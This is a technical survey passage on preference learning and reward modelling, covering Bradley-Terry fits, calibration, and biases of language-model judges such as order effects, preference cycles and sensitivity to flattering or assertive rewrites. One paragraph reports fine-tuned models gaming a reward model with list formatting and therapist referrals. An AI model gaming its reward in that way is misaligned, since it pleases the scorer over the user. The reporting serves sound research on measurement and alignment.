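Shi and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to outcomes that none of a condition's 80 runs produced. This was initially 0.8 percentage points, averaged over 153 conditions where a hazard was possible but not certain. After Bradley-Terry training with 64 comparisons per condition, it was 39.0 points in one training run and 43.1 in another. Training on the same comparisons with the judge-aware loss resulted in 0.5 and 0.6 points. The Bradley-Terry models still usually gave the highest probability to the right outcome, so testing only the top prediction would have missed the increase.

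More comparisons didn't reduce the misplaced probability, which was 33.1 points with 16 comparisons per condition and between 37.8 and 43.1 points with 64 or more. The calculated optimum was 37.9 points, and a model trained on exact average feedback, equivalent to unlimited comparisons, reached 38.3. Extra data removes random error, but here it brings the model closer to the wrong distribution.

The optimum also predicted which outcomes would gain probability. With 1,024 comparisons per condition, the trained model was 8 to 9 percentage points from the optimum in total variation distance, but at least 34 points from both the true distribution and the starting model. The optimum was a better prediction than flattening the starting distribution until the same total probability had moved.

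Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes. The last column compares the value of the robot's decisions with that of a model trained on the judge-aware loss, in hundredths of the value of a successful push.

| Setting, 64 comparisons per condition | Misplaced probability (points) | Calculated optimum (points) | Change in decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 39.0, 43.1 | 37.9 | −3.2, −3.2 |
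| Without four impossible outcomes | 30.1, 27.4 | 28.2 | +0.8, −1.1 |
| 252 simulated runs per condition instead of 80 | 34.0, 36.9 | 34.4 | −2.8, −4.5 |
| Four other candidate distributions | 34.6 to 41.1 | 37.8 to 39.1 | −1.8 to −6.9 |

The second row excludes self-contradictory outcomes, such as a cube that has dropped below the table but ends up on it. The third checks whether some apparently absent outcomes are merely rare. Misplaced probability fell by 4.9 points in one run and 6.2 in the other. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out a fall of more than 5 points, the limit they had set in advance, but most of the effect remained. Of the four other candidate distributions, three had uniform shares of 5%, 50% and 100%, and one was centred on the true distribution instead of the model's prediction. Bradley-Terry training moved a similar amount of probability even with that one. The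 effect also appeared on 300 conditions not used in training.

### The cost to decisions

The robot pushes if the predicted hazard probability is at most 23%, a threshold chosen to suit the original model. A success scores 1, a hazard scores −3, and refusing to push scores 0. In one condition, Bradley-Terry training raised the predicted hazard probability to 36.7%, although the true value was 20.0%, so the robot would refuse a push it should make. Across the trained conditions, such mistaken refusals rose from 1.7% to about 13%.

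Decisions based on the Bradley-Terry model were worth about 0.103 successes each, compared with 0.134 for the judge-aware model. The gap was smaller on unseen conditions, at 0.013 to 0.018. Choosing a new threshold for each model removed the gap, because Bradley-Terry training had mostly kept the conditions in the right order of risk. But choosing these thresholds requires data on real outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

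The loss depends on which outcomes receive the misplaced probability. In the main experiment, almost half of it went to the four impossible outcomes, all hazards. Without these outcomes, the average loss over six runs was 0.006 successes per decision, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The models still did slightly worse at choosing between different pushes. If the penalty for a hazard is 9 instead of 3, exaggerating the risk can help. With that penalty and 64 comparisons per condition, the Bradley-Terry models did better than the judge-aware ones but worse than the original model.

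The study covers one small language model, one simulated task and one judge. It also doesn't test DPO with the starting model as the reference, which could behave quite differently. In the small example, if DPO with β = 1 started from the true probabilities, it would multiply them by the Bradley-Terry solution and end at 0.72, 0 and 0.28. The middle would stay at 0, because DPO can't raise a probability of zero, but the odds between left and right would still be wrong.

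### Experiments with people

Each simulation succeeds when the training loss matches the rule the judge uses to turn a distribution into choices, and can fail when it doesn't. The experimenters chose that rule, so their results can't show which rule people use. To find that out, one would have to know both real annotators' choices and the distribution behind them.

Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, came close by teaching people a distribution. Participants learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. Ocean fish were equally likely to have any height in a range, while the heights of farmed fish followed a bell curve. Participants then saw two fish and chose the one they thought came from the farm. If the farmed fish is equally likely to be on either side, Bayes' rule gives the first fish a probability of p(x₁)/(p(x₁) + p(x₂)) of being the farmed one,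 where p is the bell curve. A person therefore follows Luce's rule if they choose each fish with its probability of being the right answer, but not if they always pick the likelier fish.

As in the sampling procedure described earlier, participants compared each chosen fish with a new one, so the sequence of chosen fish should eventually follow the bell curve. Four groups learned different curves, with means of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and standard deviations of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. The recovered means matched the taught ones well, but the recovered curves were generally too wide. Participants may have misjudged heights slightly, or they may have followed a power rule with an exponent γ below 1, which widens a bell curve by a factor of 1/√γ. An exponent of 1/4 would double its width. The results exclude ten of the 50 recruits, eight of them because their sequences from different starting points never crossed,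 which suggests the sequences had not converged.

The fish task had a correct answer, and participants practised with feedback. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually have no correct answer or feedback, and nobody has taught them a distribution over answers. Mikkola and colleagues met a similar problem when they asked the language model Claude 3 Haiku 220 questions about which of two houses was more typical of California. The distribution they recovered averaged 4.7 people per household, compared with 3.1 in the real housing data. Claude may have been wrong about Californian households, or the method may have recovered its beliefs badly. We can't tell which from the comparisons, because there is no independent record of what Claude believed.

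## Fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning experiments on language models usually can't check the result against a known distribution, so they use other measures, such as how often another model prefers the new responses to the old ones. Most of the results below date from 2024 and 2025, and all come from models much weaker than today's best.

### Training on the chance of beating a reference

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested their log-sigmoid reward on two Anthropic datasets, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and took prompts for fine-tuning from the other half. The language model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model in Google's PaLM 2 family. As described earlier, the reference was the base model's 85th percentile for helpfulness and a stock refusal for harmlessness.

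Two models that were not used in the fine-tuning evaluated the results. One was a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data. A response counted as a win if its score was above the 85th percentile of the base model's scores for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, prompted to choose between a response from the fine-tuned model and one from the base model. It made the choice eight times for each order of the pair, and the majority choice was the winner.

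According to both judges, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance from the base model. The resulting responses also had fewer very low and very high scores. Models trained on raw scores had learned tricks that raise the reward model's scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a therapist or lawyer. Both tricks were much less common with the log-sigmoid reward.

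An ablation on the helpfulness data tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than using raw scores. Skipping the subtraction amounts to using zero as the reference score for every prompt, which can be far too low for some prompts and far too high for others. Treating σ(r) as the probability that a response is good is therefore harmful in practice as well as unjustified in theory.

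Wang and colleagues also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and counted a response as a win only if it scored above the base model's median on both. The sum of log-sigmoids beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 responses from the base model. Difficulties with reinforcement learning can't explain the second result, and reward hacking probably contributes little to it, so it supports the idea that adding log-sigmoids favours responses that are good in both respects.

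These experiments show that the transformation is useful, but they don't test whether σ(r − r_ref) is accurate as a probability. Testing this would require comparing the predicted chances of beating the reference with how often people prefer the response. Another reward that levels off at high scores might have worked as well, such as σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, which Fu and colleagues use.

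To make training more stable, Fu and colleagues average this reward over M reference responses:

(1/M) · Σ σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref,m)), summing over m = 1, …, M

If the references are random draws from the base model, this average estimates the probability of beating a random opponent.

### Training towards the choice distribution

Xiao and colleagues tested preference matching in 2024 on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using 112,000 training examples of human preferences. For each test prompt, the trained model π wrote two responses, y₁ and y₂. They then compared the model's relative probability of y₁,

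π(y₁) / (π(y₁) + π(y₂))

with the reward model's probability that y₁ beats y₂. The KL divergence between the two, averaged over prompts, is zero if the model matches the reward model perfectly.

| Model | β | Standard training | Preference matching, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
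| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

Preference matching reduced the divergence in every row of the table. The paper's headline results, drops from 2.23 to 1.57 and from 1.16 to 0.68, are the largest for each model.

Even the improved divergences are large. If the language model puts almost all its probability on one of the two responses while the reward model scores them equally, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, about the same as the best result in the table. A divergence of 1.57 would result if the language model put all its probability on a response to which the reward model gives only a 21% chance. Large ratios between the two responses' probabilities are hard to avoid, because a language model rarely gives two long texts similar probabilities.

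The target also changes with β, because Xiao and colleagues divide the reward model's scores by β. At β = 0.1 every score becomes ten times as large, which turns a 60% preference into a 98% one. The headline result for OPT-1.3B therefore measures closeness to much more extreme preferences than those the reward model fitted to the data. At β = 1, where the scores keep their original scale, the divergence fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

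The method replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus only for text whose probability under the base model is at least α. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this way of identifying natural text is somewhat arbitrary. Whole responses almost never reach such probabilities, so the thresholds make sense only if the program applies them to one token at a time.

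In that case, the guarantee of matching no longer holds exactly. The optimum weights each response by exp(r) times the base model's probability of every token below the threshold. Two equally preferred responses then have different probabilities if one contains more unusual tokens.

A token-level threshold would also favour long responses. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two next tokens and splits the remaining 0.1 among rare ones. With α = 0.3, the two common tokens each get a weight of 1, so the weights sum to 2.1 instead of 1. If every position were like this, the total weight of all responses of a given length would grow by a factor of 2.1 with each extra token. This may be why Llama-2-7B's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens at β = 1 and α = 0.3.

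Matching the reward model is only indirect evidence of matching people's preferences. If the reward model gives a response a 90% chance of winning but only half of people prefer it, a model that matches the reward model perfectly reproduces the error. Finding the best response only requires the reward model to rank responses correctly, but matching preferences also requires the right gaps between scores. None of the paper's measures (divergence from the reward model, length, perplexity, entropy and distance from the base model) involves human judges. A direct test would compare the model's responses with the choices of many people asked the same question.

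### Why training on win rates falls short

Zhang and Ranganath ran a more controlled test in 2025. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the Anthropic data and on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked several responses to each prompt. For each dataset, they trained one judge model and used it both to relabel all the comparisons and to measure win rates. A mismatch between the training and test preferences therefore couldn't explain a poor result.

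Fine-tuning on the preferred responses and DPO with a strong penalty for diverging from the base model both achieved the modest win rate the theory predicts. DPO with a weak penalty did worse than predicted, and standard reinforcement learning on Bradley-Terry scores did much worse. Replacing the learned reward model with the true judge made the results worse, so errors in the reward model were not the main cause of the shortfall.

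The experiments that used average win probability as the reward show how large the problem is. Under exact optimisation, a smaller β can't lower the win rate, because the derivative of the win rate with respect to 1/β is the variance of w under the trained model. The win rate also can't fall below 50%, the win rate of an unchanged model. The table gives the actual win rates over the starting model when the true judge supplied the reward.

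| Dataset | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45.1% | 68.4% | 66.4% | 65.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 52.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 52.1% |

The full study covered 72 combinations of dataset, judge, reward function and β. In 19 of them, the trained model lost to the original model more often than it won. No reward function was consistently best.

Zhang and Ranganath blame the optimisation. Across the 72 combinations, the final training loss predicted the win rate well (p < 0.001), while β (p = 0.13) and the choice of judge (p = 0.97) did not. This correlation combines losses on different scales, so it doesn't show what makes the optimisation hard. Noise may contribute, because most of the rewards compared one response from the current model with one from the starting model.

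Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the optimiser matters. (This Wang is not the lead author of the log-sigmoid paper.) They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct twice with the same reward model, once with PPO, the algorithm used in all the reinforcement learning above, and once with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. On Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, the starting model scored 55.7, the PPO version 58.6 and the REINFORCE version 85.0. The REINFORCE version's answers were about 19% longer than the PPO version's, which may have raised its score.

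DPO is easier to optimise, but a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. The loss covers only the recorded pairs, so a model can learn to rank them correctly while shifting probability towards worse responses that appear in no pair. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend measuring win rates during training and keeping the version with the highest win rate.

### Classifying winners and losers

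A reward model doesn't have to compare responses during training. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) label every winner 1 and every loser 0, ignore which responses were paired, and train an ordinary classifier. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

With enough data, this classifier learns the probability of a real event for a single response. If both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution μ, a response y wins a share w(y) of its appearances, where w(y) is its average win probability against opponents from μ. Cross-entropy training recovers that share, with no arbitrary constant left over. In the running example, with opponents from the base model, the classifier would return 0.764, 0.633 and 0.389.

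These values still depend on the opponents, and their log-odds differ from Bradley-Terry scores. In the example, the log-odds gap between A and B is 0.63, compared with 0.69 in Bradley-Terry scores, and the gap between B and C is 1.00 instead of 1.10. Sun and colleagues accept such distortions because they only want the right order.

Sun and colleagues did more than 12,000 runs with six versions of Gemma and Llama models. An existing "golden" reward model served as the annotator. It labeled the higher-scoring of two responses as preferred with probability σ(b·Δr), where Δr is the score difference. Varying b produced error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the golden reward model scored that response.

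Classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry models and were less affected by noisy labels, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with scores b·r, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data rather than from a failure of the Bradley-Terry model.

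Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which in principle could give the reward scores for those prompts a common zero. Reward models trained on such comparisons picked better responses. The gain was largest when two responses to the same prompt tended to be of similar quality, because a random response to another prompt then gave a clearer contrast.

But the golden reward model could make these cross-prompt comparisons easily because it had already scored every response on one scale. If it learned that scale from comparisons within prompts, the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary, and the new labels depend on it. Human annotators might also find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice.

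### Comparisons and grades for the same responses

Most studies can't separate the effect of the label format from the effect of the data, because graded and compared responses come from different datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators graded each response in a pair on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. After the researchers removed unclear cases, 7,118 pairs remained.

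Annotators' preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness grades. But annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal grades, so comparisons capture distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in several ways and tested how often each one picked the better response in RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs.

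| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting helpfulness grades (regression) | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, standard loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |
| The same, with the last training step extrapolated | 94.1% |

When Bradley-Terry training used the strength of each preference, it performed about as well as regression. Combining the two gave the best results.

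However, the changes that help with ranking can distort the probabilities. The weighted loss counts a "much better" label three times and a "slightly better" label once. Suppose two annotators find y slightly better than y', and one finds y' much better. The standard fit gives y a win probability of 2/3, but the weighted fit gives it 2/5, which reflects how strongly annotators feel as well as how often they prefer y. The researchers also dropped the 22% of comparisons whose average preference was close to zero, so the reward model was trained on few close comparisons and may be overconfident about them.

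*HelpSteer2-Preference* calls its regression scores well calibrated, meaning that they usually stay between 0 and 4, where each number has a stated meaning. Its best Bradley-Terry model produced scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on the same benchmark. Regression is therefore better suited to discarding all responses below a fixed grade. Still, a predicted grade is an average, not a probability. An average of 2 could mean that everyone gave a 2 or that half gave 0 and half gave 4.

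*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why training on grades can help with comparisons. Suppose the true grades are Bradley-Terry scores and every predicted score is within e of the true one. The difference between two scores is off by at most 2e. The win probability is the logistic function σ of that difference, and the slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the win probability is off by at most e/2. Accurate win probabilities don't guarantee accurate scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged.

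### A probability for every grade

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. The model reads a prompt and a response, and the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" to "9" become the distribution of grades after normalisation. Writing S and S' for the grades of y and y', and treating them as independent, the paper defines

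P(y ≻ y') = Σ P(S = k) · P(S' < k), summing over k = 1, …, 9

Training on comparisons maximises this probability for the recorded winners. Bradley-Terry is the special case of the continuous version in which each response's quality is its score plus random Gumbel noise. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which gives the σ formula.

Comparisons alone don't determine what the grades mean. Suppose A gets an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, while B always gets a 6. A then wins with probability 0.7, and lowering all these grades by 3 doesn't change that. As with Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons don't fix a zero point, so the grades can all shift by the same amount as long as they stay within the scale.

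Training on pairs also pushes the grades apart. Moving a small probability ε from the winner's grade k to grade k + 1 changes its win probability by ε · P(S' = k), which is never negative. Winners therefore move towards 9 and losers towards 1, and a response can get a 9 just for beating weak opponents.

The paper fixes the scale with extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. Training steers good responses towards grades 7 to 9, normal ones towards 4 to 6, and bad ones towards 1 to 3. Not every response needs a label, so developers can also use ordinary comparisons. In a test on role-playing conversations, a Bradley-Terry model's top choice was a good response for 51.2% of prompts, compared with 55.8% for the model trained with quality labels.

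### Measuring calibration

Predicted probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events predicted at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Most of the studies above don't measure calibration for single responses. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and Ranganath report win rates, while Xiao and colleagues report agreement with a reward model. Sun and colleagues measure the quality of the selected responses, although they could have checked the calibration of their classifier's probabilities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* measures ranking accuracy.

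*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures calibration. The paper adds up the grade probabilities within each of the three quality levels and compares the totals with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. It reports the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% confident about 100 responses and right about 80 of them, the gap for that group is 10 percentage points.

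| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.6% | 26.7 points |
| Trained on comparisons | 81.0% | 10.6 points |
| With quality labels added | 90.9% | 5.2 points |

Quality labels halved the calibration error, even though the model's accuracy at ranking pairs on the same benchmark fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. Better calibration therefore doesn't require better ranking. The result covers only three broad levels of quality, and an uninformative model can also achieve a low calibration error by always predicting the overall share of good responses. The table doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model, and Bradley-Terry scores don't give a probability for each level.

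*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests how well calibrated Bradley-Terry reward models are when they predict which of four responses to a prompt is best. Adding a constant to all four scores wouldn't change the predicted probabilities, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on this test and still give no indication of whether any of the responses is good.

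## Measurements of judges and leaderboards

Grades have the fixed zero that comparisons lack, but this helps only if judges grade reliably. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of judgment on political texts. In one dataset, people had judged which of two campaign advertisements was more negative. Any two advertisements could be paired, so a single Bradley-Terry fit put them all on one scale. Experts had also rated the advertisements one at a time. The rank correlation between the two human measures was 0.85, and for a set of survey answers about immigration it was 0.77. People therefore rank texts similarly, but not identically, under the two methods.

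Licht and colleagues then gave both tasks to language models, which either picked the more extreme of two texts or graded single texts from 1 to 9. With five worked examples in the prompt, the grades from Qwen-2.5-72B correlated with the human Bradley-Terry scores at 0.87 for the survey answers, 0.92 for the advertisements and 0.66 for speeches in congressional hearings. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the model's comparisons had lower correlations of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56, even though the human scores also came from comparisons. Earlier work had found that people measure such qualities more accurately by comparing, but this advantage doesn't seem to carry over to language models.

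### Irrelevant features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how judges compare two answers that differ only in something the judge should ignore. They started with answers that followed every rule in 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. They made these answers more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any rules, then asked four open models which version followed the rules better.

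The right verdict is a tie. The judges gave both versions the same grade 85% to 93% of the time when they graded each separately from 1 to 7, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when they compared the two directly, although the prompt allowed ties. Each judge therefore gave equal grades but picked a winner for at least 80% of these pairs.

The researchers also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from six chatbots. They rewrote the answer that a judge had rejected, changing its style but not its facts. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in direct comparisons and 9% of the time when it was inferred from grades.

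A low switching rate doesn't prove good judgment, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 never switches. In a more informative test, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the formatting rules with an assertive one that broke some of them. The assertive tone sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but it hardly changed the accuracy of grades. This supports grading for tasks with clear criteria, though the test covered only formatting rules and two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

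*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge graded two sets of answers, and the average grades for the two sets differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, neither of which was statistically significant. Both judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, but on many questions with nearly equal grades the winner changed from one run to the next. Bradley-Terry predicts this for responses with equal scores, since each should win half the time, so a single verdict does not show a real difference.

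### The distribution behind a grade

A language-model judge computes a probability for every grade before it outputs one. Suppose it gives response A an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45, and gives response B a 7 with certainty. Comparing the most likely grades ranks A above B, 8 to 7, even though A's average grade is 5.75 and B's is 7. Averages also distinguish many responses that have the same most likely grade.

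In most of the tests by Licht and colleagues, averages matched human scores better than the most likely grades did. The most likely grades tend to cluster, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Averaging didn't spread its grades out, because the model put almost all its probability on a single grade each time. Without worked examples, Llama's averages ranked the advertisements nearly as well as those of Qwen-2.5-72B (0.89 against 0.91), but its typical error was more than twice as large. That error matters to a developer who wants to accept every answer above a fixed grade, though it may not matter to one who only needs a ranking.

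The full distribution also gives the probability of an event for a single response, such as a grade of at least 7. In the example, this probability is 0.55 for A and 1 for B. Calculating it doesn't require another response. But it describes the judge's uncertainty, so a developer still has to check it against human grades before treating it as the chance that people would approve.

Comparing responses by which is more likely to get the higher grade can create a cycle, as with nontransitive dice. Suppose A always gets a 3, B gets a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 5 otherwise, and C gets a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such cycles were negligible in practice compared with those from direct comparisons. Ranking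 by average grade can't create cycles.

### Order effects

Many judges favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes last. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama-3-8B on 76%.

The study's main test used six answers to each of 650 questions, and judges compared all 15 pairs for each question. In the harder version, a single model wrote all six answers, so the differences were small. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judges in the study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these cases. Human judges were not a reliable standard either, with an inconsistency rate of 33% on complex tasks.

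The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of either position but doesn't restore the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the judge in the running example, with strengths 6, 3 and 1, also multiplies the first response's odds of winning by 8.

| Comparison | Preferred one shown first | Preferred one shown second | Average | Odds |
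|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.941 | 0.200 | 0.571 | 1.33 |
| B over C | 0.960 | 0.273 | 0.616 | 1.61 |
| A over C | 0.980 | 0.429 | 0.704 | 2.38 |

Under Bradley-Terry, the first two rows imply odds of 1.33 × 1.61 ≈ 2.13 for A over C, but the actual odds are 2.38. The averages also understate every preference. For example, A beats C 70% of the time instead of 86%. If the position bonus is the same for every pair, a developer can recover the original scores exactly by averaging the log-odds or by adding a position term to the model.

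### Preference cycles

Interpreting a reported cycle rate requires two baselines. The first is a judge who decides three comparisons by coin flips. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the rate is 25%. The second is a judge who follows Bradley-Terry perfectly, who also produces cycles when each pair gets only one verdict. In the running example, this judge produces a cycle in one triple of verdicts in seven. A cycle violates the model only if it appears in the underlying probabilities.

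*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025; this Xu is not the lead author of *GenARM*) examined those probabilities. It used four sets of three models and the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a standard test set. For each pair of models in a set, it computed how strongly a judge preferred one model's answer to the other's, averaging over both orders of the answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were cyclic on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rates were between 20.9% and 22.9%, close to the 25% expected from coin flipping. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences depended on the order of the answers.

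In a separate test on a public collection of chatbot answers, Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent triples in 7.6% of samples for Llama-3-70B and 10.8% for Llama-3-8B. Stronger judges produced fewer cycles, but a judge with fewer cycles is not always more accurate. Xu and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning reduced order effects but increased cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also found more cycles with reasoning, although the verdicts became more accurate.

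Results also depend on how researchers count verdicts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with each pair shown in both orders. They counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, and found cycles in 0.0% of triples for every judge. In between 4% and 29% of triples, A tied with B and B with C, but A didn't tie with C. This pattern isn't irrational, because two differences can each be too small for a judge to notice while their sum is large enough.

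In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare people in need of housing or emergency care. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of people grew. The researchers formed smaller groups by sampling at random from the full group, so the expected share is the same at every size, whatever the judge does. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, the share falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of items, because each added item widens the range of scores. The difference between the two results therefore isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry.

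They also found that Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but the rankings from Qwen2.5-7B agreed most closely across repeated runs. So a judge can be consistent within one run and still give a different ranking in the next.

Tripathi and colleagues also came close to testing Luce's choice axiom. They had Llama 3 judges rank three responses, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced response came last, the order reversed in 7% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter judge and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When it came first, the rates were 13.5% and 17%. Some reversals would happen even if the axiom held, because a judge can rank the same three responses differently on another try. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell from these figures how badly the axiom fails, but they give no reason to rely on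 the axiom.

### Consequences for a Bradley-Terry fit

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a verdict equal the difference between the two responses' scores. Brocai and Becker point out that reversing a verdict therefore hardly changes the likelihood when the scores are nearly equal, but changes it a lot when they are far apart. In their simulation, every judge agreed with 60% of human verdicts, but the recovered rankings got worse as more of the errors fell on pairs with very different scores.

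Real judges mostly err on close pairs. For five of the six judges, presentation order changed the verdict in 22% to 43% of the closest quarter of pairs, but in only 3% to 16% of the most distant quarter. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of all pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and only 0.25 with consistency on close ones.

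The measured inconsistencies often do little harm to a ranking of texts that clearly differ in quality. They matter more when a developer wants accurate probabilities, and when responses are close in quality, as they are when one model writes all the candidates.

In *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), eight small open models compared summaries of news articles. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores once to each judge's probabilities and once to its verdicts alone, which count a probability of 0.6 as a full win. When every pair is compared, the first fit ranks summaries by average win probability and the second by the number of opponents they beat. If the probabilities followed Bradley-Terry, the two rankings would be identical. But for Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of coherence, the correlation with human scores was 0.45 using probabilities and 0.51 using verdicts, so the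 probabilities deviated from Bradley-Terry enough to change the ranking.

With all eight judges pooled, probabilities did better than verdicts, averaging 0.494 across four qualities compared with 0.473. Estimating a separate scale for each judge, which gave erratic judges less weight, raised the average to 0.505. Estimating these scales requires no human labels, but Qian and colleagues warn that it can't detect a bias that most judges consistently share.

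When every pair is compared, Bradley-Terry scores and simple averages of the same probabilities must give the same ranking. The paper nonetheless reports that Bradley-Terry ranks summaries better, and attributes the improvement to the model's global structure. The improvement more likely comes from the correction for order effects, which the paper describes only for the Bradley-Terry fits. The paper also reports an average cycle rate of 0.44 for sets of six responses, which is impossible because at most 8 of the 20 triples in such a set can be cyclic, a rate of 0.40.

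### From votes to ratings

A public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena scores whole language models instead of single responses. It can count each vote as a win for the model that wrote the preferred answer and fit Bradley-Terry scores by maximum likelihood. It then converts scores to the scale of Elo's chess ratings by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding a constant. On this scale,

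P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i))/400))

where R is the rating. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes. As with other Bradley-Terry scores, only the differences between ratings have a meaning.

The 64% is an average over prompts, voters and the different answers each model might give. The higher-rated model could have a 64% chance of winning on every prompt, or it could always win on 28% of prompts and be evenly matched on the rest. The rating doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't give the probability that a particular answer will win. It also can't give the probability that an answer is correct or acceptable, because both answers in a comparison can be wrong.

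### Averaging over prompts

Even if votes on each prompt follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the models' average win rates against each other may not. The table shows an example with three models and two equally common prompts. It gives the score gap on each prompt, with the resulting win probability in brackets.

| Comparison | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 over M2 | 4 (98.2%) | 0 (50%) | 74.1% |
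| M2 over M3 | 0 (50%) | 4 (98.2%) | 74.1% |
| M1 over M3 | 4 (98.2%) | 4 (98.2%) | 98.2% |

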